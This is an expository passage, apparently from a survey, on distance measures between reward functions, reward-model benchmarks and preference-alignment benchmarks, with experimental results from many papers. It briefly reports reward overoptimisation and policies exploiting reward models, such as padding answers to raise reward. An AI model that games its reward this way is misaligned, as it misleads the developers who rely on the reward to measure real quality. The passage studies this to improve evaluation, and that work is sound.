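Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on randomly generated environments with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They took pairs of random reward functions and moved from one to the other in 16 steps, so that the sample would include both similar and unrelated pairs. This gave 49,152 pairs. For each pair they computed every measure. They also computed the regret of using the optimal policy for one reward function when the other is the true one, normalised it, and averaged it over both directions.

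| Canonicalisation | Norms | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | $L_2$, $L_2$ | 0.778 |
| DARD | $L_2$, $L_2$ | 0.782 |
| VAL (STARC) | $L_2$, $L_2$ | 0.856 |
| VAL (STARC) | $L_1$, $L_1$ | 0.873 |
| DARD | $L_1$, weighted $L_1$ | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | $L_1$, weighted $L_1$ | 0.876 |

The weighted norms multiply each step by its probability, so impossible steps have no effect. The best measure, in the last row, is not a STARC metric, because it doesn't remove redistribution. DARD with well-chosen norms also beats the $L_2$ version of STARC. So part of STARC's advantage over the published forms of EPIC and DARD comes from the norms rather than from canonicalisation.

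However, STARC is much less sensitive to a bad choice. With normalisation, VAL's correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 across all combinations of norms, while EPIC's ranged from 0.052 to 0.830. Without normalisation, VAL's correlation never exceeded 0.171.

The test computes regret only for optimal policies, so it does not measure how well any distance tracks the worst-case regret in the theorems. The random rewards may also favour STARC, because the researchers drew a separate reward for every next state. This puts a lot of variation into the component that EPIC leaves in even though it has no effect on policies. Reward functions for real tasks may contain less of this variation.

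A second test used Reacher, where states and actions are continuous and the distances have to be estimated from samples. The true reward penalises large movements and distance from the target. The $L_2$ distance from the true reward is not halved here, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Reward function | Expected relation to the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | Identical (0) | 0.897 |
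| Second, less important target added | Similar | 1.257 |
| Random | Unrelated (about 1.41) | 1.378 |
| Negative | Opposite (2) | 1.706 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are wrong. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated distances to noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute values. That explains why 0 became 0.9, but not why the distance for the opposite reward came out too small. Noise in both reward functions makes them look less related than they are, which pulls every estimate towards 1.41. In terms of correlation, 1 became about 0.60 and −1 became about −0.46.

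The paper does not regard this as a fundamental problem for ranking reward functions, but it is a problem for guarantees. An estimate that is 0.9 even for a perfect match cannot show that a reward function is close enough to be safe.

### Cost and missing data

VAL also has to estimate $V^\pi$ separately for each reward function. Nyanhongo and colleagues call this somewhat contradictory for a method meant to avoid policy learning, because estimating the values requires many rounds of updates and can take about as much computation as finding a good policy. That comparison is fairest in small environments, where a program can solve either problem exactly. In larger ones, estimating the value of one fixed policy is usually easier than searching for the best policy, and the fixed policy can be one that already exists.

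Their own Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), described earlier, needs no such values. They proved that, when steps are missing, the leftover shaping relative to the size of the rewards is at most $M/3Z$ for SRRD, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC, where $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest reward. These ceilings assume that hardly any of the steps that follow the environment's normal course are missing, and a lower ceiling doesn't prove that the error is smaller in a particular case.

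The experiments give more direct support. The distance between a reward function and its shaped version should be zero. On 20-by-20 grids, SRRD came closer to zero than EPIC or DARD when the data covered few of the possible steps. Nyanhongo and colleagues then used the distances to identify agents from their reward functions, by finding the most similar functions from known agents. In a simulated drone battle, with rewards inferred from behaviour, accuracy was 78.3% with SRRD, 65.1% with DARD and 63.7% with EPIC. On hospital records with hand-written rewards, the differences were small, with 59.2% for SRRD, 57.3% for DARD and 56.5% for EPIC. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 and better than DARD in 24.

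None of these experiments included a STARC metric or compared the distances with regret. SRRD removes shaping but not redistribution, so it gives 0.01 in the coin example, as EPIC and DARD do. It is better at recognising when two incomplete records describe the same reward function than at judging how much a person would lose.

### Errors in inferring preferences from behaviour

STARC's main theoretical use so far has been to study how badly inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong. These algorithms assume a model of how a person's rewards produce her behaviour, and that model is never exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one when the model is slightly wrong. They measured this distance with the halved $L_2$ version of STARC, using a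 canonical form with the smallest possible norm.

Under the Boltzmann model, an algorithm can be wrong about how noisy the person's choices are and still recover the right ordering of policies. But if it assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned and true reward functions, and two reward functions that far apart are nearly unrelated.

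Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.96 and the algorithm assumes 0.95. Behaviour cannot reveal shaping, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a reward function $R$ from

$$R+k\bigl(0.95\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\bigr)$$

for any number $k$. At the person's real discount factor, the added part is ordinary shaping plus a leftover of $-0.01\,k\,\Phi(s')$. If the kitchen has a potential of 1 and every other room has 0, then $k=1{,}000$ adds a penalty of 10 for each step that ends in the kitchen, and $k=-1{,}000$ adds a bonus of 10. Larger values of $k$ make the leftover swamp $R$ entirely. The same behaviour is then compatible with two nearly opposite reward functions, almost 1 apart. By the triangle inequality, the true one cannot be much closer than 0.5 to both.

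The same limit applies, with redistribution in place of shaping, if the algorithm is slightly wrong about where actions lead. Small errors in the observed policy are worse. Skalse and Abate proved that, for a broad class of assumptions including the Boltzmann model, such errors rule out any guarantee below a distance of 1, which amounts to no guarantee.

These results concern the worst case over all reward functions, so they show that accurate inference cannot be guaranteed, but not that typical algorithms make such errors. Few designers would accept an inferred reward function that gave a bonus of 10 for entering the kitchen if nothing else suggested that entering it mattered. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that considering fewer reward functions might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true one is included. They also describe STARC as a strong standard and suggest that weaker measures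 might allow weaker guarantees.

How strong the standard should be depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that understanding a demonstrator requires knowing her true preferences, but merely imitating her behaviour doesn't. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) makes the intended use part of the measure. If a learned reward function will score an unseen trajectory, its error is the largest mistake it makes on any trajectory. If it will guide planning in a known environment, the measure can take into account that environment's transition probabilities.

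Abdel Sadek and colleagues also use a measure without STARC's standardisation when the person is still learning her task. In tasks with several states, they compare the long-run values of actions, take the largest error in each state, and give more weight to states the person has visited often. Redistribution doesn't affect this measure because long-run values already average over next states, but rescaling and shaping do affect it. A STARC distance would ignore errors from rescaling and shaping because they leave the ordering of policies unchanged.

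## Pairwise accuracy in reward-model benchmarks

Developers of language models have no true reward function to compare a learned one with, so they can't compute its STARC distance or the regret it causes. Instead, they usually have pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one as better. They train a reward model on some of these pairs and test it on others. Its pairwise accuracy, the main score in most reward-model benchmarks, is the share of test pairs it ranks correctly.

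Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard training method, which uses a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses to the same prompt have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, a judge prefers the first with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. In principle this captures how much better one response is than another, because judges agree more often when the gap is larger. But training can't measure large gaps. If the scores equalled the user's utilities for the five replies, judges would prefer A to B 73% of the time and D to E almost always. If E's utility were −10 instead of −100, they would still choose E over D only about once in 24 million comparisons, so no realistic dataset could distinguish the two utilities.

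Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of n responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model with an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which repeatedly samples responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### The choice of test pairs

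Pairwise accuracy is one minus the Kendall tau distance, computed over the pairs in the benchmark. If a benchmark includes each of the ten pairs of replies once, Agent 1 scores 40% and Agent 2 scores 60%. A developer who chose the more accurate agent would train the assistant on Agent 2's preferences, and the assistant would learn to give the dangerous reply.

A different mix of pairs can reverse the result. Agent 1 ranks every pair that includes E correctly and every other pair wrongly, while Agent 2 does the opposite. If a share $q$ of the test pairs include E, Agent 1's accuracy is $q$ and Agent 2's is $1-q$. The benchmark therefore gives the higher score to Agent 1, the safer agent, only if more than half of the pairs include E. A benchmark that always pairs a good response with a clearly bad one could meet that condition if its designers thought to include E.

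### A test with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues ran an early test of whether accuracy predicts the outcome of optimisation. They trained ten reward models on the same data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairings. The test pairs came from RewardBench, a benchmark that Nathan Lambert and co-authors released in 2024, and the optimisation used its 2,733 distinct prompts.

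Their outcome measure was the normalised drop ratio described earlier, which rises as regret falls, so a positive correlation means that higher accuracy tends to go with lower regret. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Wen and colleagues expected this difference because best-of-n is a more local and stable form of optimisation. Even so, copies with similar accuracy often led to quite different outcomes.

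This was a favourable setting for accuracy because the ten models shared an architecture and a dataset and differed only in random label errors. Real reward models also have systematic faults, such as a bias toward long answers. When the researchers varied the amount of training data instead of flipping labels, the correlation was lower than when they varied model size.

The best test pairs depended on the optimisation method. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative when the better response in each pair was middling and the worse one was poor. For PPO, it was most informative when the better response was among the best and the worse one was middling. The proposed explanation is that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model's judgement of very good responses matters more.

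The choice of prompts also affected how strongly accuracy correlated with the outcome. For best-of-n on maths prompts, the correlation was 0.61 for accuracy on maths pairs and only 0.24 for accuracy on coding pairs. Matching the category did not help with PPO, where the correlation for maths was 0.15. As the researchers paraphrased more of the test prompts, the correlation fell steadily for PPO but was less affected for best-of-n.

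Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for accuracy slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two, and for a fixed number of comparisons the advantage disappeared with PPO.

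A theoretical argument suggests that accuracy should be enough. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, $d=\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)$ points of true reward. Wen and colleagues relate $d$ to accuracy numerically, but the relation also has a short exact form:

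$$d=\sin^2\!\bigl(\pi(\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12)\bigr).$$

At 75% accuracy, half of any gain in score is real, and at 90% accuracy about 90% of it is.

The best-of-n results did not all follow this curve. As selection became stronger, the true reward hardly fell when the standard was the model trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every copy when the standard was the 15%-flipped model. A drop in true reward while the score keeps rising is called overoptimisation. Pairings with similar accuracy showed very different amounts of overoptimisation, so their errors can't all have been independent noise.

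### Reward variance

An accurate reward model can also fail because it hardly distinguishes between the responses that a policy is likely to give. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores when responses come from the policy $\pi$. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent responses:

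$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\bigl[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\bigr].$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reward variance depends on the gaps between them. Since doubling every score would quadruple the variance, the researchers put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

Low variance slows learning because of how RLHF algorithms update the policy. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number per response, and a higher number makes that response more likely. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the number for response $y$ is

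$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(y')]\bigr).$$

The second factor is small when every likely response scores close to the average, and the first is small when only a very unlikely response has an unusual score. In both cases the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

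They prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. In the five-reply example, suppose the starting assistant gives A, B, C and D equally often and never gives E. A reward model that copies the user's utilities, scaled to a range of 1, is perfectly accurate. But most of that range separates E from the other replies, so the variance of its rewards for this assistant is only 0.0001.

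Another reward model gives A a score of 1, and gives E, D, C and B scores of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. It correctly ranks only the four pairs that include A, for an accuracy of 40%, but its variance is 0.18. Training with either model would eventually lead the assistant to give A, but would be much faster with the inaccurate one. With $n$ possible responses, the same construction gives an accuracy of $2/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

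The theorem covers how quickly the assistant improves, not how much harm the reward model does. A low-variance reward model leaves the assistant roughly where it started, while a high-variance one that gives the highest reward to the wrong response quickly makes it worse. The proof also assumes a separate parameter for each response and exact gradients rather than estimates from samples.

Experiments with ordinary language models gave similar results. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each of six reward models, and used another reward model to represent the true reward. Five of the six were imperfect, and the sixth ranked everything correctly but compressed the gaps between rewards. The table shows how well each property predicted the rise in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

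| Property of the reward model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The figures are negative partly because the experiment deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with low variance. Six reward models are also too few for precise estimates. At first, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from these models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

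Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between language models. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every starting model. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

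No single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy, so a score meant to predict RLHF results must account for the policy being trained. Best-of-n is simpler in one respect, because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best available response, however small the gaps between scores. This isn't guaranteed when the reward model is imperfect.

### RewardBench and human votes

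RewardBench, which Wen and colleagues used, tests reward models' accuracy on pairs of responses from chat, reasoning and safety. *RM-Bench* (2024) reuses RewardBench's prompts with responses that differ in subtle errors and in style. Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores gave larger best-of-n gains on coding and maths problems.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared reward models' benchmark scores with people's opinions of the language models trained using them. They took nine popular reward models with strong RewardBench results and used each to choose between responses from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set of choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs without sampling new responses. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind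 comparisons of the resulting models.

The trained models had human ratings from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. Across the nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings.

The same project produced a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 human judgements from Chatbot Arena, and another contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses whose correctness a program can check. Of the measures that Frick and colleagues tried, pairwise accuracy on the human judgements was the best predictor, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Measures of how well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of 20 language models had almost no predictive value. Frick and colleagues suggest that such rankings lose too much detail through averaging.

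With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true correlation may also be lower because the researchers picked the best of many measures. A finding more relevant to harm is that the correlation rose to 0.80 when they scored each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. Their explanation is that a language model can exploit any weak area during training, and an average hides those areas.

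The negative result for RewardBench seems to contradict Wen and colleagues, who found a clear positive correlation on the same benchmark. The choice of reward models probably explains much of the difference. Label flipping produced models that ranged from good to very poor, which makes a correlation easy to find. Frick and colleagues compared only strong models, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. Some of those models may also have been tuned to do well on RewardBench.

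### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts are new questions from real users, and in most categories a reward model has to pick the one correct response from four. Random guessing scores 25% in those categories, compared with 50% on pairs. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench.

Choosing among four responses is closer to best-of-n than comparing two is, but it doesn't solve the problem of stakes. On the five sets of four responses from the running example, Agent 1 never picks the user's favourite and Agent 2 picks it once, so they score 0% and 20%.

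A category called Ties does better. It covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The score rewards a model for placing every right answer above every wrong one, and for leaving a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. If we count A to D as right and E as wrong, Agent 1 passes because its utilities have a gap of 107 between right and wrong answers and a spread of only 3 among the right ones. Agent 2 fails because it puts E first. This works because someone has already sorted the replies into acceptable and unacceptable, which adds information about stakes that a plain ranking lacks.

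The overall score also hides such failures, because it is an unweighted average over six categories. A reward model that got every safety question wrong and everything else right would average 83.3% and rank second among the models in the paper, behind one with 84.1%.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-n results well. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven tests in which each reward model chose from 16 responses. The researchers used a fairly weak language model to write the responses because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation may therefore be lower for the language models that developers now use.

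The results for PPO were much less encouraging. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models came from the same family as Tulu and had suitable training data. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on the tests. Three reward models built on a different version of Llama had the highest RewardBench 2 scores, from 69.5 to 72.6, but their policies averaged only 54.5 to 56.4.

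The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but it depends entirely on three very poor models that the researchers trained on flipped labels. The table gives the Pearson correlations for the other 14, calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Benchmark | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
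| *RM-Bench* | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human judgements | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 |

These negative correlations arise because the mismatched reward models in this sample happened to have high scores, and accuracy made hardly any difference among the well-matched ones. They don't mean that accuracy is harmful. A benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model without helping a developer choose between good ones. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training method to one's own language model instead of using that reward model directly.

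Razin and colleagues' theory might explain the mismatch, since a reward model from another family may give similar rewards to the responses the policy is likely to produce. This is a guess, because Malik and colleagues did not measure reward variance. They did find that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were built on.

### Results since RewardBench 2

Later benchmarks cover more specialised uses. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), *Long-form RewardBench* tests whether a reward model can judge whole documents and find errors at different positions in them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether it can follow a particular user's criteria when the responses are of similar general quality. Its Spearman correlations were 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to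 0.14 for two earlier personalised datasets. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and if so, none of the correlations is reliably different from zero.

The outcome measure used to validate a benchmark can be as doubtful as the benchmark. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, checks its rankings of reward models against best-of-n results. But it scores the chosen responses with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text and, as the paper acknowledges, does not fully capture whether a response is therapeutically appropriate.

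Developers have reported the same gap between benchmark scores and training results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on Nvidia's reasoning models, found RewardBench useful overall, but a higher score did not always lead to better results after RLHF. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to increase its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

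Many recent reward models are language models that write out a judgement. *R-Align* (2026) found that their accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, correlated only 0.37 with RLHF results, while a score that also checked the reasoning behind each verdict correlated 0.95. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect, and the comparison included the paper's own reward models.

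The clearest case of more accurate judges training worse policies comes from creative writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges trained policies with higher peak ratings from a large reference judge. One version of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version from the same training run, with 82.3%.

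This evidence is weaker because the reference judge also gave only verdicts and came from the same family of models. When a different judge compared the policies' stories, it preferred those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. A highly rated policy could also write repetitive stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy trained by a verdict-only judge began with the same line.

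Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two judges and found that the more accurate one also trained the better policy. The judges decide whether a science answer meets each criterion in a list. A small judge that reads its verdict from a language model's internal activations scored 0.835 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.609 for a larger judge that writes its verdict. The policies they trained scored 0.643 and 0.594, respectively.

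A reward model can separate responses too little or too much. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward model that compressed the scores for each group of answers into about a quarter of the available range. An alternative based on the model's confidence in each comparison gave almost the maximum reward for trivial differences. Simple verdicts on pairs worked better than both methods.

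### Testing on the policy's own answers

If the right score depends on the policy, one remedy is to test a reward model on that policy's responses, but the evidence for this is mixed. Wen and colleagues found that sampling test pairs from the language model they were optimising lowered the correlation for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64 but raised it slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy.

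*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) supports testing reward models on the policy's own responses, even for best-of-n. In its image-captioning experiments, retraining on checked outputs from the policy improved the reward model's choice of captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. The paper recommends testing how well a reward model picks the best of the samples from one's own policy.

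A test before training can still become outdated, because the policy's responses change as it learns. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) therefore checks the reward throughout training, on all 25,600 answers that a small language model produced in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers for all 100 steps, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the reward. The researchers could check every answer because they had an answer key. Most preferences that reward models are meant to capture have none, so the same check would require new human judgements as the policy changes.

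## Alignment benchmarks that compare a model's preferences with people's

Other benchmarks test the finished language model rather than the reward model used to train it. They ask the model questions that people have also answered, then measure how far apart the answers are. Researchers can't read a model's preferences directly, so they have it answer opinion polls, decide moral dilemmas or choose between pairs of outcomes. These methods yield different kinds of data, so the benchmarks use different distance measures.

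### Survey answers

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew Research had put to Americans. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer and compared it with the share of people who chose that answer. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least work that turns one distribution into the other, where moving probability further along the answer scale takes more work. For answers numbered 1 to $N$ it has a simple form, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses for ten-point scales:

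$$W(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\bigl|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\bigr|.$$

$F_P(k)$ is the share of answers numbered $k$ or lower. The OpinionQA alignment score is the average of $1-W/(N-1)$ over all questions, so a perfect match scores 1. The researchers compare refusals separately.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, chose a different measure for GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys. Their score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. *CultureBank* (2024), which uses the same score, gives the distance as

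$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the answers. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" gets the same distance as one that always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance to account for that order.

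The two distances can rank models differently. Suppose a survey asks how often an assistant should explain how to do something dangerous when a user asks. People are split between "never" and "rarely". One model answers "rarely" every time, while another is erratic and sometimes answers "always".

| | People | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Rarely | 50% | 100% | 20% |
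| Often | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Wasserstein distance, divided by 3 | | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The steady model is closer to people by the Wasserstein distance, because half of its answers are off by one step, while 30% of the erratic model's answers are off by two steps. The erratic model is closer by the Jensen–Shannon distance, because more of its answers overlap with people's.

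The Wasserstein distance gives the more sensible ranking here, but only by a narrow margin, because it treats the four answers as equally spaced. If we place them at 0, 1, 50 and 100 to reflect how much harm each policy would do, the scaled distances become 0.005 and 0.30. We can likewise use the user's utilities as positions for the five replies. Always giving D is then 0.03 from always giving A, and always giving E is 1 away, which are the normalised regrets of Agents 1 and 2. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 1 for both agents, since neither ever gives A. Opinion polls rarely measure how much worse one answer is than another, so the benchmarks don't have these positions.

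### How much the method matters

The choice of distance affects published results too. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had language models answer 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, sometimes as a member of a group such as Republicans or Protestants. The researchers compared the models with a baseline that gives every answer equal probability. By the Wasserstein distance, base models (those not trained as assistants) beat the baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons. By total variation, which ignores the order of the answers, they beat it in only 11.

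How the researchers asked the questions could reverse the ranking. When they sampled individual replies from Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, the base version had a Wasserstein distance of 0.44 from people's answers, against 0.64 for the version trained as an assistant. When they asked each version to predict the percentage of people giving each answer, the distance was 0.46 for the base version and 0.35 for the assistant. The assistant was better at describing public opinion but worse at reproducing its variety. Neither result shows how the assistant would act on a question that divides people.

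*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that changing the sampling method can shift a model's measured distance from people by more than the distance between countries. Libovický measured distance as the squared difference between average answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Between pairs of countries, it ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering, its distance from Americans was 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 when it always took the most likely next word.

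A model can also closely match people on each question but have an unrealistic pattern of answers across questions. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický computed the correlations between answers to every pair of questions, for people and for models, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. The Mistral setup with the closest average answers was 1.62 from Americans on this measure, while human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 from each other. The model's answers were much more strongly correlated with each other than people's were.

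Averages can also mislead by hiding errors in the spread. In a noodle-buying experiment, Moon, Kim and colleagues (*Beyond Averages*, 2026) found that models could match people's average purchases, but none reproduced the distribution of quantities better than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions.

Early surveys found that models best matched Western opinion, and newer work still finds large gaps. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports close matches with countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and poor ones with Bangladesh, Myanmar, Libya and Egypt. For three of its seven models, the worldwide average of human answers matched every country at least as well as the model did. *SimBench* (2025), which combines 20 datasets, found a trade-off between standard alignment training and the ability to simulate diverse opinions.

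A higher score isn't always better. Santurkar and colleagues warn against optimising for their score indiscriminately, since a model that perfectly matched a group would also match any racist views the group holds. The earlier objection that preferences can be the wrong standard applies here too.

### Moral dilemmas

The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The dilemmas vary nine factors, including the ages of the people at risk and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, researchers estimate how much a change, such as from elderly to young, alters the probability that respondents spare someone, averaged over the other factors. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, applied the same method to language models and measured the Euclidean distance between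 the two lists of nine weights:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\bigl(w_i^{\text{model}}-w_i^{\text{people}}\bigr)^2}.$$

Comparing weights uses more information than comparing rankings, because weights record how strongly each factor affects choices. But errors of the same size count equally on every factor, whether it concerns saving more lives or favouring athletes over less fit people, and in either direction. If people's weight on a factor is 0.1, models with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 are equally far away, although only the second reverses the preference. This distinction matters because Takemoto found that models from 2023 often agreed with people about the direction but had stronger preferences.

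In a much larger study of 75 model configurations, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) found that the distance between a model's preferences and people's is roughly proportional to model size to the power −0.10. A tenfold increase in size therefore shortens the distance by about 21%, and halving it takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained only half of the variation. Models that reason at length were closer to people, especially among smaller models.

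The human weights in both studies are worldwide averages. If half of all people strongly favoured one group and half strongly favoured the other, the average weight would be near zero, and a model with no preference would appear perfectly aligned even though it disagreed with both halves.

### Fitted utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover a model's utilities over a wide range of outcomes. They showed 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. Each answer had to be "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated the questions with the options swapped. They then gave each outcome $i$ an average utility $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$. They chose these numbers so that the model's probability of picking outcome $i$ over outcome $j$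 would be as close as possible to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i-m_j}{\sqrt{v_i+v_j}}\right).$$

The function $\Phi$ converts a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability. The utilities fit the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A).

To compare models, Mazeika and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It depends on the choice of zero point but not on the unit. For the raw utilities of the user and Agent 2, it is −0.39. Adding 100 to each of the user's utilities raises it to 0.84, even though her preferences haven't changed. Subtracting each list's average first removes the dependence on the zero point and turns the cosine into the correlation that EPIC uses.

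Comparing fitted utilities can therefore identify the dangerous agent, as EPIC can, provided the fit captures how bad E is. As with reward models, choices between guaranteed outcomes can't show how bad E is, but choices between lotteries could. Mazeika and colleagues included some lotteries, but used them to test whether a lottery's utility equals the expected utility of its outcomes. The match was closer in larger models.

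Their exchange rates come closest to measuring stakes. They fitted the utility of $N$ units of a good as $a\ln N+b$, then calculated how much of one good a model would trade for another. By this method, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model could easily have a preference like that and still score high on similarity over 500 outcomes.

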